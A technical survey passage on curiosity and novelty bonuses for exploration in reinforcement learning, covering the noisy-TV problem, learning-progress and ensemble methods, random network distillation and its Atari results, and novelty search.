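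This failure is known as the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment that Burda and colleagues tested in a maze. The maze had nine rooms, with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Without curiosity the agent never found the reward, and with curiosity it typically learned to collect the reward every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, both with the inverse-model encoder and with the fixed random one, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the runs were long enough. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, also from 2018, describes the result more strongly, saying that the agent learns to switch channels forever.

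The inverse-model encoder filtered out white noise in *Doom* but not the television, probably because the agent controls the television. The inverse model has to infer from the change in the picture that the agent changed the channel. The encoder therefore has to keep some information about the picture, and the forward model can't predict the next picture.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, provide evidence for this explanation. They distinguish noise that is present in a place from noise that the agent triggers, and test the second kind on a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. They gave the car an extra control that freezes it and replaces its observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. An agent using inverse-model features visited 91% of the bins without the extra control and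 13% with it, the largest drop among the seven methods compared.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The coin and the door differ in the kind of uncertainty they contain. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real randomness, and no amount of data removes it. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, a model that predicts q has an average squared error of

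p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) is aleatoric, and (p − q)² is epistemic. If the coin is fair (p = 0.5) and the model predicts q = 0.8, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.09. Training removes the 0.09 and leaves the 0.25. The prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for the sum, but an agent that is supposed to learn should be rewarded only for the 0.09.

In principle, a bonus for information gain avoids the noisy-TV failure if the agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. Suppose the agent considers a fair coin and a two-headed coin equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. The first toss removes 0.31 bits on average. A toss that lands tails rules out the two-headed coin, so the bonus for every later toss is zero. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that bonuses of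 this kind converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how the environment behaves.

Large neural networks don't provide such a distribution by default, and obtaining one takes a lot of computation, especially when the observations are images. The remedies below reward only the epistemic part and need less computation.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's own remedy, also from 1991, was to pay for improvement instead of error. In the version that Bhaskara and Wang describe, the program measures the model's error on a transition, trains the model on that transition, and measures the error again:

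r = ‖f_before(s, a) − s′‖ − ‖f_after(s, a) − s′‖

When the bonus is the reduction in prediction error, a door whose error starts at 1 and halves at each visit gives bonuses of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which never total more than 1. The coin should give no bonus, because predictions of its flips cannot improve.

In practice the agent still gets some reward, because the program measures improvement on the same toss it has just trained on. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way toward each result. When the coin lands heads, the prediction rises to 0.55 and the squared error for that toss falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. The agent gets a reward of about 0.05, and it would have got the same for tails, but the model is no better at predicting the next toss. Under this simple rule the reward is 19% of the squared error before the update in every state, so the agent would prefer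 the coin just as much as before.

Large networks don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows that a good measure of progress has to use observations the model hasn't trained on yet, and average over enough of them for the randomness to cancel out. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they filtered the observations instead.

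### Disagreement among several models

In 2019, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed training several models on the agent's experience and paying for the variance of their predictions. In the notation of Hou and colleagues,

r = Varᵢ[ fᵢ(s, a) ]

where fᵢ is the i-th model. After enough tosses, every model predicts 0.5 for the coin, so the variance is zero. In an unfamiliar state, five models might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.08. The actual outcome does not appear in the formula, so a random outcome can affect the bonus only through what the models learn from it. Caron and colleagues treat such a group of models, or ensemble, as a practical approximation to information gain.

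In the car experiment, the ensemble covered 91% of the bins without noise, the most of all seven methods, but only 61% with the noise control. One reason may be that the models' predictions for noise converge only after each model has seen enough of it to predict its average, which takes far longer for images or lists of random numbers than for a coin flip. Until then, their disagreement rewards the agent for staying with the noise. The ensemble also takes several times as much computation as a single model. And if all the models make the same mistake, for example because they share a design that can't represent some pattern, the agent gets no bonus for a place it doesn't understand.

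### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues returned to learning progress with a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring. It uses one network to predict the next observation and another, the error model, to predict how large the first network's errors are. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program records the logarithm of the prediction network's mean squared error on the new observation.
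2. This number goes into a short queue of recent errors, about 100 entries long.
3. After a fixed number of steps, the program trains the prediction network on the stored experience. It trains the error model on the queue, whose entries come from the prediction network as it was before this update.

The bonus is the difference between the error that the old network would probably have made and the error that the current network did make:

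r = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, f(o, a))

where o and o′ are the current and next observations, f is the prediction network, g is the error model and MSE is the mean squared error. For the coin, both terms settle at log 0.25 and the bonus is zero. With random images, single bonuses come out positive or negative and average to zero once the prediction network stops improving. The program measures both errors before it trains on the observation, so the coin can't produce false progress as it did above.

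Because of the logarithm, the bonus depends on the proportion by which the error falls. An error that falls from 1 to 0.5 gives a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69, and so does an error that falls from 0.01 to 0.005. A state can therefore keep giving large bonuses long after the model predicts it accurately enough for any practical purpose, as long as the error keeps shrinking by the same proportion.

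Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the bonus is at least 1/c times the information gain, where c is a positive constant. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error. Under a further technical condition, the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Hou and colleagues call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem only shows that the agent learned little when the bonus is small, and the agent may also have learned little when the bonus is large. The theorem also averages the old error over a distribution of possible models, whereas the algorithm uses the recorded errors of one network.

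The tests are more convincing. In the simplest one, the model saw a handwritten 0 that was always followed by the same 0, and a handwritten 1 that was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Learning Progress Monitoring gave both about the same bonus from the start, and both bonuses reached zero after about 150 steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it from the error needed about 400 steps, and gave larger bonuses for the random digits in the meantime. Hou and colleagues also tested three versions of a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions: one without noise, one with a wall of flickering pixels, and one that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph when it stood idle. Their agent visited an average of 1,348 positions across the three versions, 7.6% more than the next best method.

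On the car task, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 77% of the bins without noise and 67% with it, by far the smallest drop. Without noise, though, the ensemble covered more, at 91%. With noise the ensemble covered 61%, but Learning Progress Monitoring's advantage there is small, given that there were only five runs and its coverage varied by about 15 points between them. It may have covered less than the ensemble without noise because an agent rewarded only for improvement has little reason to stay where the model needs a lot of data before it starts to improve.

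### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang start from a broader reward, the amount by which each training step reduces the model's total error over every transition the agent has seen. Computing this directly would mean retesting the model on all of those transitions after every step. They avoid this by adding up the rewards over all of training and grouping them by transition. Suppose the model's error on some transition is 1 when the agent visits it, falls to 0.6 after later training, and is 0.3 at the end. The improvements are 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7, the error at the visit minus the final error. The intermediate values cancel as long as later improvements count as much as earlier ones.

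The reward for a visit is therefore the current error minus the error that will remain when training ends. For the door the remaining error is zero, and for the coin it is 0.25, so the coin pays nothing once the model has learned to predict 0.5. Nobody knows the remaining error in advance, so Curiosity-Critic trains a second network, the critic C, to estimate it:

r = e(s, a) − C(s, a)

where e(s, a) is the model's error on the transition just seen. After each training step, the program measures the model's error on that transition again and trains the critic to predict the result. If the critic's estimate for a noisy state is too low, the agent earns a bonus there and returns, which gives the critic more data and raises the estimate. Schmidhuber's two rewards are special cases. Setting C to zero gives the raw error, and setting it to the error measured after a single training step gives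 one-step learning progress.

On average, the critic learns the quantity that one-step progress subtracts. It improves on one-step progress by averaging over many visits and similar states, which removes most of the randomness of a single sample. Learning how hard a state is to predict is also easier than learning to predict it, so the critic can be accurate long before the model is.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs. RND avoids randomness in the prediction target because its predictor copies a network that never changes.

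| Bonus | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| RND, given the pixel pattern | 6.84 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Same reward with the true noise level | 1.74 |

An agent rewarded for raw prediction error moved into the noisy half within a few thousand steps and stayed there. The agent with the critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random moves. A learning-progress bonus did much better than raw error but slightly worse than no bonus. Visit-count bonuses did badly because they don't distinguish noisy cells from learnable ones.

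This setting favours the critic. The model receives only the agent's position, so the critic only has to learn how noisy each cell is, and neighbouring cells are similar. There are no walls, and random movement easily reaches the learnable half, which is why it outperformed most of the bonuses. The experiment tests whether a bonus avoids noise, but hardly tests whether it can get an agent to a hard-to-reach place. Bhaskara and Wang leave tests on Atari and other image-based environments to future work.

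### The alarm environment

These remedies all assume that an agent explores well if it is rewarded for learning but not for noise. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, October 2026) examines what happens when an agent maximises a bonus perfectly. Its environment is built around a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings.

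The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and shows a digit and a random colour after each button press, but never any information about the alarm. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. It knows the rule that produces the digits and colours, so it can learn nothing from them.

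Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by whether an agent could use its record of one to produce a convincing record of the other. An agent that inspected can produce a convincing record of play mode. It knows the display's rule, so it can invent the digits and colours and copy the alarm signal from its own record. An agent that played cannot produce a convincing record of inspection. If the alarm has been silent for a thousand steps, it may never ring or it may ring at step 1,001, and the agent's record is the same in both cases. The agent can only guess what inspection would have shown, and any rule for guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Inspecting is therefore strictly more informative than playing. If a policy inspects with probability s, its worst-case error is (1 − s)/2, however long it then listens.

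Viteri and colleagues then worked out which policies maximise several well-known bonuses in this environment.

| The bonus pays for | What the best policies do |
|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations (a pseudo-count) | Skip inspection, for any fixed run of 64 steps or more |
| Surprising observations | Skip inspection, at any discount below 1 |
| Control over future observations (empowerment) | Skip inspection, at any discount below 1 |
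| Information gain | Inspect, at any discount below 1 |

The machine has only four possible observations, and the count bonus for each is 1/√n at its n-th appearance. After inspection, almost every observation is the same one, so the bonuses total about 200 over 10,000 steps. In play mode, an agent that keeps pressing the button for the higher digit divides its time among three observations, and its bonuses total about 340 over the same number of steps. The reward for surprise is also larger in play mode. The first observation gives two bits in either mode, but after that the random colour adds another bit at every display step in play mode and nothing after inspection.

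Information gain favours inspection, because the display's known randomness gives no reward and discounting makes it better to learn about the alarm at once. Without discounting, however, every policy has the same expected total of two bits. An agent that skips inspection gradually becomes almost certain as the silence continues, so on average its uncertainty still disappears, although a late alarm always remains possible. This happens only because the alarm has infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that when the agent assigns positive probability to each of finitely many possible environments, undiscounted information gain always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher.

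Bonuses for changes in belief can fail in a different way, by rewarding an agent more for learning less in smaller steps. In another example, an agent can learn four random bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. One bonus equals the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four bits at once moves the agent from a probability of 1/16 for each combination to certainty about one, a total change of 1.875. Learning a single bit halves the possibilities and always counts as a change of 1, so three steps give a total bonus of 3. The agent therefore prefers to learn only three bits, even when γ is 0.9. Information gain ranks the options correctly, because it is four bits for the first and three for the second.

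These results concern policies that maximise the bonus exactly. The proofs show that better optimisation cannot fix the count, surprise and empowerment bonuses in this environment, because the policy that maximises them skips inspection. Viteri and colleagues explicitly make no claim about training, and the proofs do not show that an agent trained by gradients would reach that policy or would fail to inspect along the way. A half-trained policy still chooses actions partly at random, so it may sometimes inspect because it has not yet learned to avoid it.

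The alarm environment also differs from ordinary training in two ways. The agent gets one run with one irrevocable choice, while an agent in a game or a simulated maze starts over thousands of times and can inspect in one episode and play in the next. The bonuses in the analysis reset with each run, whereas a lifelong count would give very small bonuses for the display's four observations by the hundredth episode. The paper does not analyse ensemble disagreement, Learning Progress Monitoring or Curiosity-Critic. All three should give little bonus for the display once their models have learned its rule, which removes the reason to play. It is unclear whether they would give a large enough bonus for a single informative observation at the start to make the agent inspect, and none of the noise tests above includes such a choice.

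## Random network distillation

Burda and Edwards had demonstrated the noisy-TV failure in their large-scale study of curiosity. Later in 2018, they and their colleagues published a way around it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The bonus is still prediction error, but the model now predicts the output of a second neural network whose weights are random and fixed, so the correct prediction for a given screen is always the same.

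### The algorithm

Random network distillation (RND) adds two networks to the policy, a target f and a predictor f̂.

1. Before training, the program gives the target random weights, which it never changes. The target turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning.
2. The agent acts and reaches a new screen s′. Both networks process s′, and the agent receives the bonus ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖², the squared distance between their outputs.
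3. The program trains the predictor on the screens the agent has just seen, to reduce this same error.
4. It trains the policy on the task reward and the bonus together, then returns to step 2.

Suppose the target outputs (0.8, −0.3) for a screen and the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.1). The bonus is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. After training on many similar screens, the predictor might output (0.7, −0.2), and the bonus drops to 0.02. "Distillation" is the usual term for training one network to copy another.

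The method needs no density model and no model of the environment. The bonus also takes little compute, so the method suits training that runs many copies of a game in parallel. Burda and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small.

### What the error measures

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a predictor can be wrong:

- It has seen too few similar examples (epistemic uncertainty).
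- The right answer is random (aleatoric uncertainty).
- It lacks information it needs, or is too simple to represent the answer.
- Training fails to find the best predictor that the network could represent.

An exploration bonus should reward only the first source of prediction error, a lack of training data on similar screens. RND is designed to remove the second and third, which are randomness in the target and a predictor too limited to match it. The target network is fixed, so it always gives the same output for the same screen, and the designer can make the predictor at least as large as the target so that it is able to copy it. If the screen shows a coin flip, for example, heads and tails are just two images, and the bonus almost disappears once the predictor has learned the target's output for both. RND does not remove the fourth source, the optimizer's failure to find a predictor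 that matches the target.

To test whether the error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each training set mixed zeros, which stood for familiar states, with one other digit, which stood for rare ones. They varied the proportions but kept the total number of images constant, then measured the error on new images of the other digit. The error was smaller when the training set contained more examples of that digit.

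A good enough training method might find a copy of the target, which would predict correctly on every possible input. The bonus would then vanish everywhere, including places the agent has never been. Burda and colleagues found that ordinary gradient training did not generalise this far in their MNIST experiment.

That answer holds for digits but not in general. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, trained a predictor on points on a circle. Its error was low on the circle but also in the middle, where there were no training points. By analogy, an agent that had walked all the way around a courtyard would get almost no bonus for entering it.

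Their explanation treats both networks as infinitely wide. In that idealisation, the predictor's output at a new point is a weighted sum of the target's outputs at the training points. The bonus is large only where the target's real output differs from this sum, so a target that varies smoothly is easy to extrapolate. Jeong and colleagues divide the target's outputs on the training data into patterns and show that the error left over from pattern i is proportional to

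(λ / (λᵢ + λ))² × qᵢ

where λᵢ measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, qᵢ is how strongly the pattern appears in the target, and λ is a small constant that stops the predictor from fitting perfectly. With λ = 1, a pattern with λᵢ = 9 leaves 1% of its strength as error, and a pattern with λᵢ = 0.25 leaves 64%. Standard RND typically uses the same design for both networks. The target then tends to consist mostly of patterns the predictor finds easy, and too little error remains to mark unvisited places.

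Jeong and colleagues replace the random network with random cosine waves. A setting α controls how quickly the target changes from one input to the next. The correlation between the target's values at two points a distance r apart is exp(−r²/2α²), so for points at distance 1 it is 0.61 when α = 1 and 0.0003 when α = 0.25. With the smaller α, the target at one point gives almost no information about its value at the other, so the predictor cannot extrapolate. Jeong and colleagues report better novelty detection and better performance on Atari games and simulated robot-arm tasks. The designer still has to choose α, which plays the same role as the coarseness of a hash code. If α is too small, nearly identical screens all look new.

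### Normalisation and two value estimates

The target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs because its weights never change. If the inputs vary little, its outputs also vary little and carry almost no information about the screen. The program therefore subtracts each pixel's running average, divides by its running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The starting values for the average and standard deviation come from a short period of random play. The program also divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, because raw prediction errors vary greatly in size between games and during training.

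*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats RND as a simple form of the optimism that underlies count bonuses. The random network assigns every state an arbitrary novelty, the predictor cancels it where the agent has data, and the value function adds up what remains along the agent's future path. On this view, the choice of random network and the way the predictor trains matter because they determine how optimistic the agent is about each unexplored state.

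Burda and colleagues also split the value estimate in two. The return separates into a task part and a bonus part, and one network with two outputs can estimate them separately:

V = V_E + V_I

where V_E is the expected return from the task reward and V_I the expected return from the bonus. The two parts can then have different discounts. In the main experiments γ was 0.999 for the task reward and 0.99 for the bonus.

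In random network distillation, the task return stops at game over, as usual, but the bonus return continues into the next game. Suppose that playing safely is worth 10 in future bonuses, and that a difficult jump leads to a secret room worth 15 but kills the player half the time. If the bonus return ends at death, the jump is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, and the agent plays safely. If the return continues, and starting a new game is worth 8, the jump is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 8 = 11.5, and the agent tries it. By dying, the agent then loses only the time it takes to get back. Burda and colleagues did not let the task return continue past death, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again indefinitely.

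The experiments partly supported these choices. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents found more rooms when the bonus return continued past game over, whether or not they were also trained on the game's score. For agents trained on the score, however, this made little difference to the average number of points. Using two value estimates did not help by itself. When both returns ended at game over, a single combined estimate did slightly better.

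### *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018

Most of the experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel for a total of 1.97 billion frames. In the first experiment, agents trained on the bonus alone, without the game's score, with five runs per setting. They consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level. In the best setting, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best return of 6,700 points. Agents scored points even though they weren't trained to, because some actions that earn points, such as picking up a key, also open the way to new rooms.

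However, Burda and colleagues note that the agent's returns were not consistently high because it had no incentive to keep interacting with an object once the interaction became repetitive.

They then added the game's score to the reward and compared RND with PPO alone and with PPO plus a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen's random features. They tested on six hard Atari games, with three runs for each method. The table shows average final scores.

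| Game | RND | PPO alone | Next-screen error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

As far as Burda et al. knew, RND was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. RND clearly helped in three of the six games. It performed about as well as PPO alone in the other three, including *Pitfall!*, where no method found any positive reward.

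PPO alone scored 2,497, which shows how much the amount of experience matters. According to Burda and colleagues, even an agent playing at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million, so over billions of frames the reward is a little less sparse than it looks.

The agent rewarded for next-screen error scored low in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The emulator repeated the previous action 25% of the time to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, so at the boundary between the rooms the model could not tell whether the next step would take the player across. RND gave no lasting bonus for this movement because both rooms soon became familiar.

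Longer training with a policy that has memory produced the best results. With 32 copies of the game and 1.6 billion frames, the average return reached 7,570. One of these runs visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, for 17,500 points. With 1,024 copies and 16 billion frames, the average reached 10,070. Burda and colleagues had to train the predictor on only a fraction of the screens so that it didn't benefit from the extra data too. The policy could then learn from more examples of each bonus before it faded. They describe these temporary bonuses as "stepping-stones to nearby novel states".

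Results also varied widely when Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with new random seeds. They attribute the variation mainly to early choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room by the left or the right. An average over three or five runs is therefore a rough estimate of the method's performance.

RND agents had two limitations that longer training did not obviously fix. Once an agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often began to play with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience. Agents also struggled to plan their use of keys. The first level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens only one door. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys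 instead of opening nearer doors for immediate points. The bonus for saving keys did not outweigh those points, and agents rarely discovered the strategy. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

Later papers on RND variants report higher scores than their own RND baselines. Pecháč, Chovanec and Farkaš (2023), in *Self-supervised network distillation*, report an average best score of 14,973 after 128 million steps, compared with 6,689 for RND under the same conditions. They also say that their agent finished the first level, which to their knowledge no method based on intrinsic motivation had done, although one of the 2018 RND runs had. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, report 8,239 for their method and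 5,494 for RND. Scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because the papers use different amounts of training and score agents differently. Fang and colleagues also give a standard error of 0.0 for RND and most other rivals on this game, which is hard to believe for five runs of a game whose scores vary so much.

### Noise in the input

RND's target is deterministic, but its input can still be random. Random screens that never repeat can attract an RND agent just as they attract one with a count bonus. This is why RND did much worse in Bhaskara and Wang's grid world when its input was the pixel pattern than when it was the agent's position.

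Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured the effect in a four-room maze where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. In one version, the agent's observation in one of the rooms included an extra number that changed at random at every step. Another version had no noise but let the agent move freely along an extra dimension unrelated to the goal. They trained PPO with RND for 300,000 steps and compared it with an agent that explores without any added bonus.

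That agent, Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning, receives a description of the goal state and no reward. It learns two functions that each output a list of numbers, φ(s,a) for a state and action and ψ(s′) for a later state. Training makes the dot product φ(s,a)·ψ(s′) large when s′ tends to follow from taking action a in state s, and small when s′ is unrelated. The policy then chooses actions for which φ(s,a)·ψ(g) is large, where g is the goal.

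At first, ψ is nearly the same for every state, so every state is similar to the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training separates those states from one another, and their similarity to the goal falls. Unvisited states are now more similar to the goal than visited ones, so the agent heads for them. Once it reaches the goal, the states along the successful route become similar to the goal, and the agent repeats the route. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the policy maximises a discounted sum of ψ(s)·ψ(g) if φ(s,a) equals the average ψ of the states that follow. The similarity therefore acts as an intrinsic reward, although the method doesn't explicitly add one.

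Several interventions support this account. When the goal did not exist in the maze, the agent still explored the whole maze, then wandered at random once nothing resembled the goal. When the experimenters set ψ in one room to the opposite of the goal's ψ, the agent avoided that room. When they replaced the lists of numbers with a plain table of similarities, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal. These were small tasks with a known goal state, so they do not show that the method would work when a designer can only score results.

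The table shows how much of the state space each agent visited, after dividing it into cells.

| Maze | Cells | PPO with RND | Goal-conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 121 | 82% | 90% |
| One noisy room | 371 | 91% | 36% |
| Irrelevant dimension | 1,331 | 65% | 40% |

High coverage is a bad sign in the noisy maze, because the random number adds 250 cells that an agent can collect by standing still in the noisy room. RND's 91% coverage is about 338 cells, so it must have visited at least 217 of those 250. RND spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent did, even after RND had found the goal.

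The noise reduced task success only slightly. Without it, the goal-conditioned agent succeeded in 98% of episodes and RND in 90%. With it, success fell by similar amounts, about 8% and 11% respectively. The random number stayed within a fixed range, so the predictor should eventually learn the target's output across that range, but 300,000 steps may have been too few to see this. The comparison also favours the goal-conditioned agent, because knowing the goal lets an agent ignore irrelevant novelty, and RND learned about the goal only from a reward for reaching it.

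### Uneven bonuses and a fading signal

A count bonus is the same for any two states with equal visit counts, but RND's bonus is not. The random target may produce outputs that are easy to predict for one screen and extreme for another. Fang and colleagues found that RND's bonuses for five states from a small data set differed markedly after equal numbers of visits.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) had reduced this problem by using many random target networks instead of one. The predictor learns their average, so one network's extreme output matters less. Fang and colleagues replaced the group of networks with a normal distribution. At each visit to a state, the program draws a new random target value with mean μ and variance σ² and trains the predictor on it. As with the Coin Flip Network, the best prediction after n visits is the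 average of the n draws, and its expected squared distance from μ is σ²/n. With σ = 1, any state visited four times has an expected bonus of 0.25. If σ is close to zero, the draws are nearly the same and the method is close to ordinary RND.

Fang and colleagues' bonus shrinks as 1/n and may fade too early, because they do not take the square root that gives the Coin Flip Network its 1/√n rate. They prove that their bonus is at most σ²/n plus a term for how far the predictor is from the best one. This bound keeps the bonus small in familiar states once the predictor has trained well, but does not guarantee a large bonus in new ones.

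The other weakness is that RND's bonus fades. Pecháč and colleagues recorded 2,700 screens from a game played by their best agent, trained the predictor on the earlier screens and tested it on later ones. The bonus soon approached zero even for screens the predictor had not seen. RND's random target distinguished well between rooms but gave similar outputs for different positions within a room, so the predictor quickly learned to match them all.

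Their solution is to train the target too. One version trains it on pairs of screens. Half the time, both are the same screen with different random distortions, and training pushes the squared distance between the target's two outputs towards 0. Otherwise the screens are different, and training pushes this distance towards 1. The target's outputs for similar screens then lie farther apart, which makes them harder to predict. In the test on recorded screens, the bonus for unseen ones stayed well above zero, with peaks when the player entered a new room.

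Over ten games, the best of their three versions clearly beat RND in eight and matched it in *Venture*. Every method scored zero in *Pitfall!*, which Pecháč and colleagues attribute to creatures that blink or move at random and kept the bonus high for reasons unrelated to exploration. A target that is more sensitive to small differences between screens is also more sensitive to these random changes, so making the signal last longer can also make the agent easier to distract.

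## What a bonus keeps of novelty search and what it loses

Counts, prediction errors and RND measure novelty, as distance to the nearest neighbours does in novelty search, but the methods differ in nearly everything else.

| | Novelty search | Reward bonus |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | The behaviour of a whole run | Each state along the way |
| Record of the past | An archive of earlier behaviours | Visit counts, or the weights of a predictor |
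| What training keeps | A population of candidates | Usually one policy |
| Task reward | Ignored | Usually added to the bonus |

### One score per run or one per step

Scoring each state gives the learner more information than scoring the whole run. Suppose an agent enters a new room at step 600 of a 1,000-step episode. The bonus arrives at that step, so the actions just before it get most of the credit and the 400 actions after it get none. Novelty search gives the whole run one score, which doesn't show which of the 1,000 actions led to it.

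Conti and colleagues nevertheless trained large networks by gradients on whole-run scores. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of a network, runs each copy, and moves the weights towards the alterations that produced the most novel behaviour:

θ ← θ + α × (1/(nσ)) Σ N(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ, for i = 1 to n

where εᵢ is the i-th random alteration, σ sets its size, N is the novelty score and α is the step size. Because each run yields only one number, the average needs many runs, and Conti and colleagues set n to 5,000 for Atari games and 10,000 for a simulated humanoid. They expected that novelty search would also combine fairly easily with policy gradients. The simplest way would be to pay the novelty score as a reward at the end of the episode, but without discounting every action in the run would then get the same credit.

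Whole-run scores also depend heavily on the behaviour characterisation. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) object that the designer's beliefs about the task determine what novelty search explores, which makes it hard to judge the algorithm apart from the designer. They examine a more general description that lists the actions an agent would take in a chosen set of states. This requires no knowledge of the task, but it can treat agents that do the same thing as different. For example, two robots might differ only in what they would do in a room that neither ever enters, and Raisbeck and colleagues argue that such robots should count as the same. For Atari games, Conti and colleagues characterised behaviour by recording the 128 numbers in the game's memory at every step and joining them end to end. This made longer playthroughs look more novel, which helped in some games and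 not in others.

Some methods combine features of novelty search and bonuses. *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) keeps the nearest-neighbour score but applies it to a learned description of single states. *SuS* (2026) keeps the bonus but computes it from a representation of the agent's strategy, on the grounds that exploration should consider changes in patterns of behaviour as well as new states.

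### A record that changes the reward

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) points out that the visit counts are the only part of a count bonus that changes, and that they are enough to compute it. But the policy usually sees only the state. If a cell gives a bonus of 0.5 on the first visit and 0.05 on the hundredth, a policy that sees only the cell can't tell which bonus to expect.

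Novelty scores change too, as the archive fills up. Conti and colleagues freeze the archive during each update, so that all the altered copies are scored against the same entries. An archive keeps its entries unchanged, as a table keeps its counts. A predictor's weights may preserve the past less well, because training on new screens can raise the error on old ones. This could renew the bonus for a place the agent left long ago, but the designer can't control when or where it happens.

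### A corridor and a decoy

Suppose an agent must cross a corridor of 20 cells. In each cell, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. An agent that acts at random makes 20 right choices in a row once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries on average.

A bonus for rarely visited cells lets the agent search for one choice at a time instead of the whole sequence of 20. If the agent has learned to walk to cell 8 and chooses at random there, it needs two tries on average to open cell 9. Opening the whole corridor this way takes about 40 tries.

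The count of 40 tries excludes the episodes the agent needs to learn each step, and it holds only if the agent never makes a mistake in a cell it has learned. If the agent chooses correctly in learned cells 95% of the time, it reaches cell 20 in only 38% of its attempts, and opening the corridor takes about 68 tries. At 80%, opening the corridor takes about 690 tries, and opening one twice as long takes about 60,000. The bonus therefore removes most of the exponential growth in tries, but only if the policy becomes reliable soon after each discovery.

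A decoy changes the result. Let ending the episode in the first cell pay 1, and let each cell pay 0.5 divided by the square root of its visits. When every cell has had n visits, walking the whole corridor earns

20 × 0.5/√n = 10/√n

The walk earns 10 when every cell is new, 2 after 25 visits to each cell, and 1 after 100. After that the agent does better by ending the episode at once. (It collects the bonus for the first cell either way, so the exact figure is about 90 visits.)

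Even this overestimates the bonus, because it assumes the agent can already walk the corridor. An agent that still chooses at random in the later cells expects 0.5 from the second cell, 0.25 from the third, 0.125 from the fourth and so on, for a total of just under 1. Moving forward is therefore worth no more than the decoy even when every cell is new, and its value falls with each visit. A policy that learns in small steps from its own episodes may settle on the decoy before it can walk far enough to earn more. MBIE-EB, Strehl and Littman's counting algorithm, avoids this because it gives every untried action the highest possible value and plans ahead.

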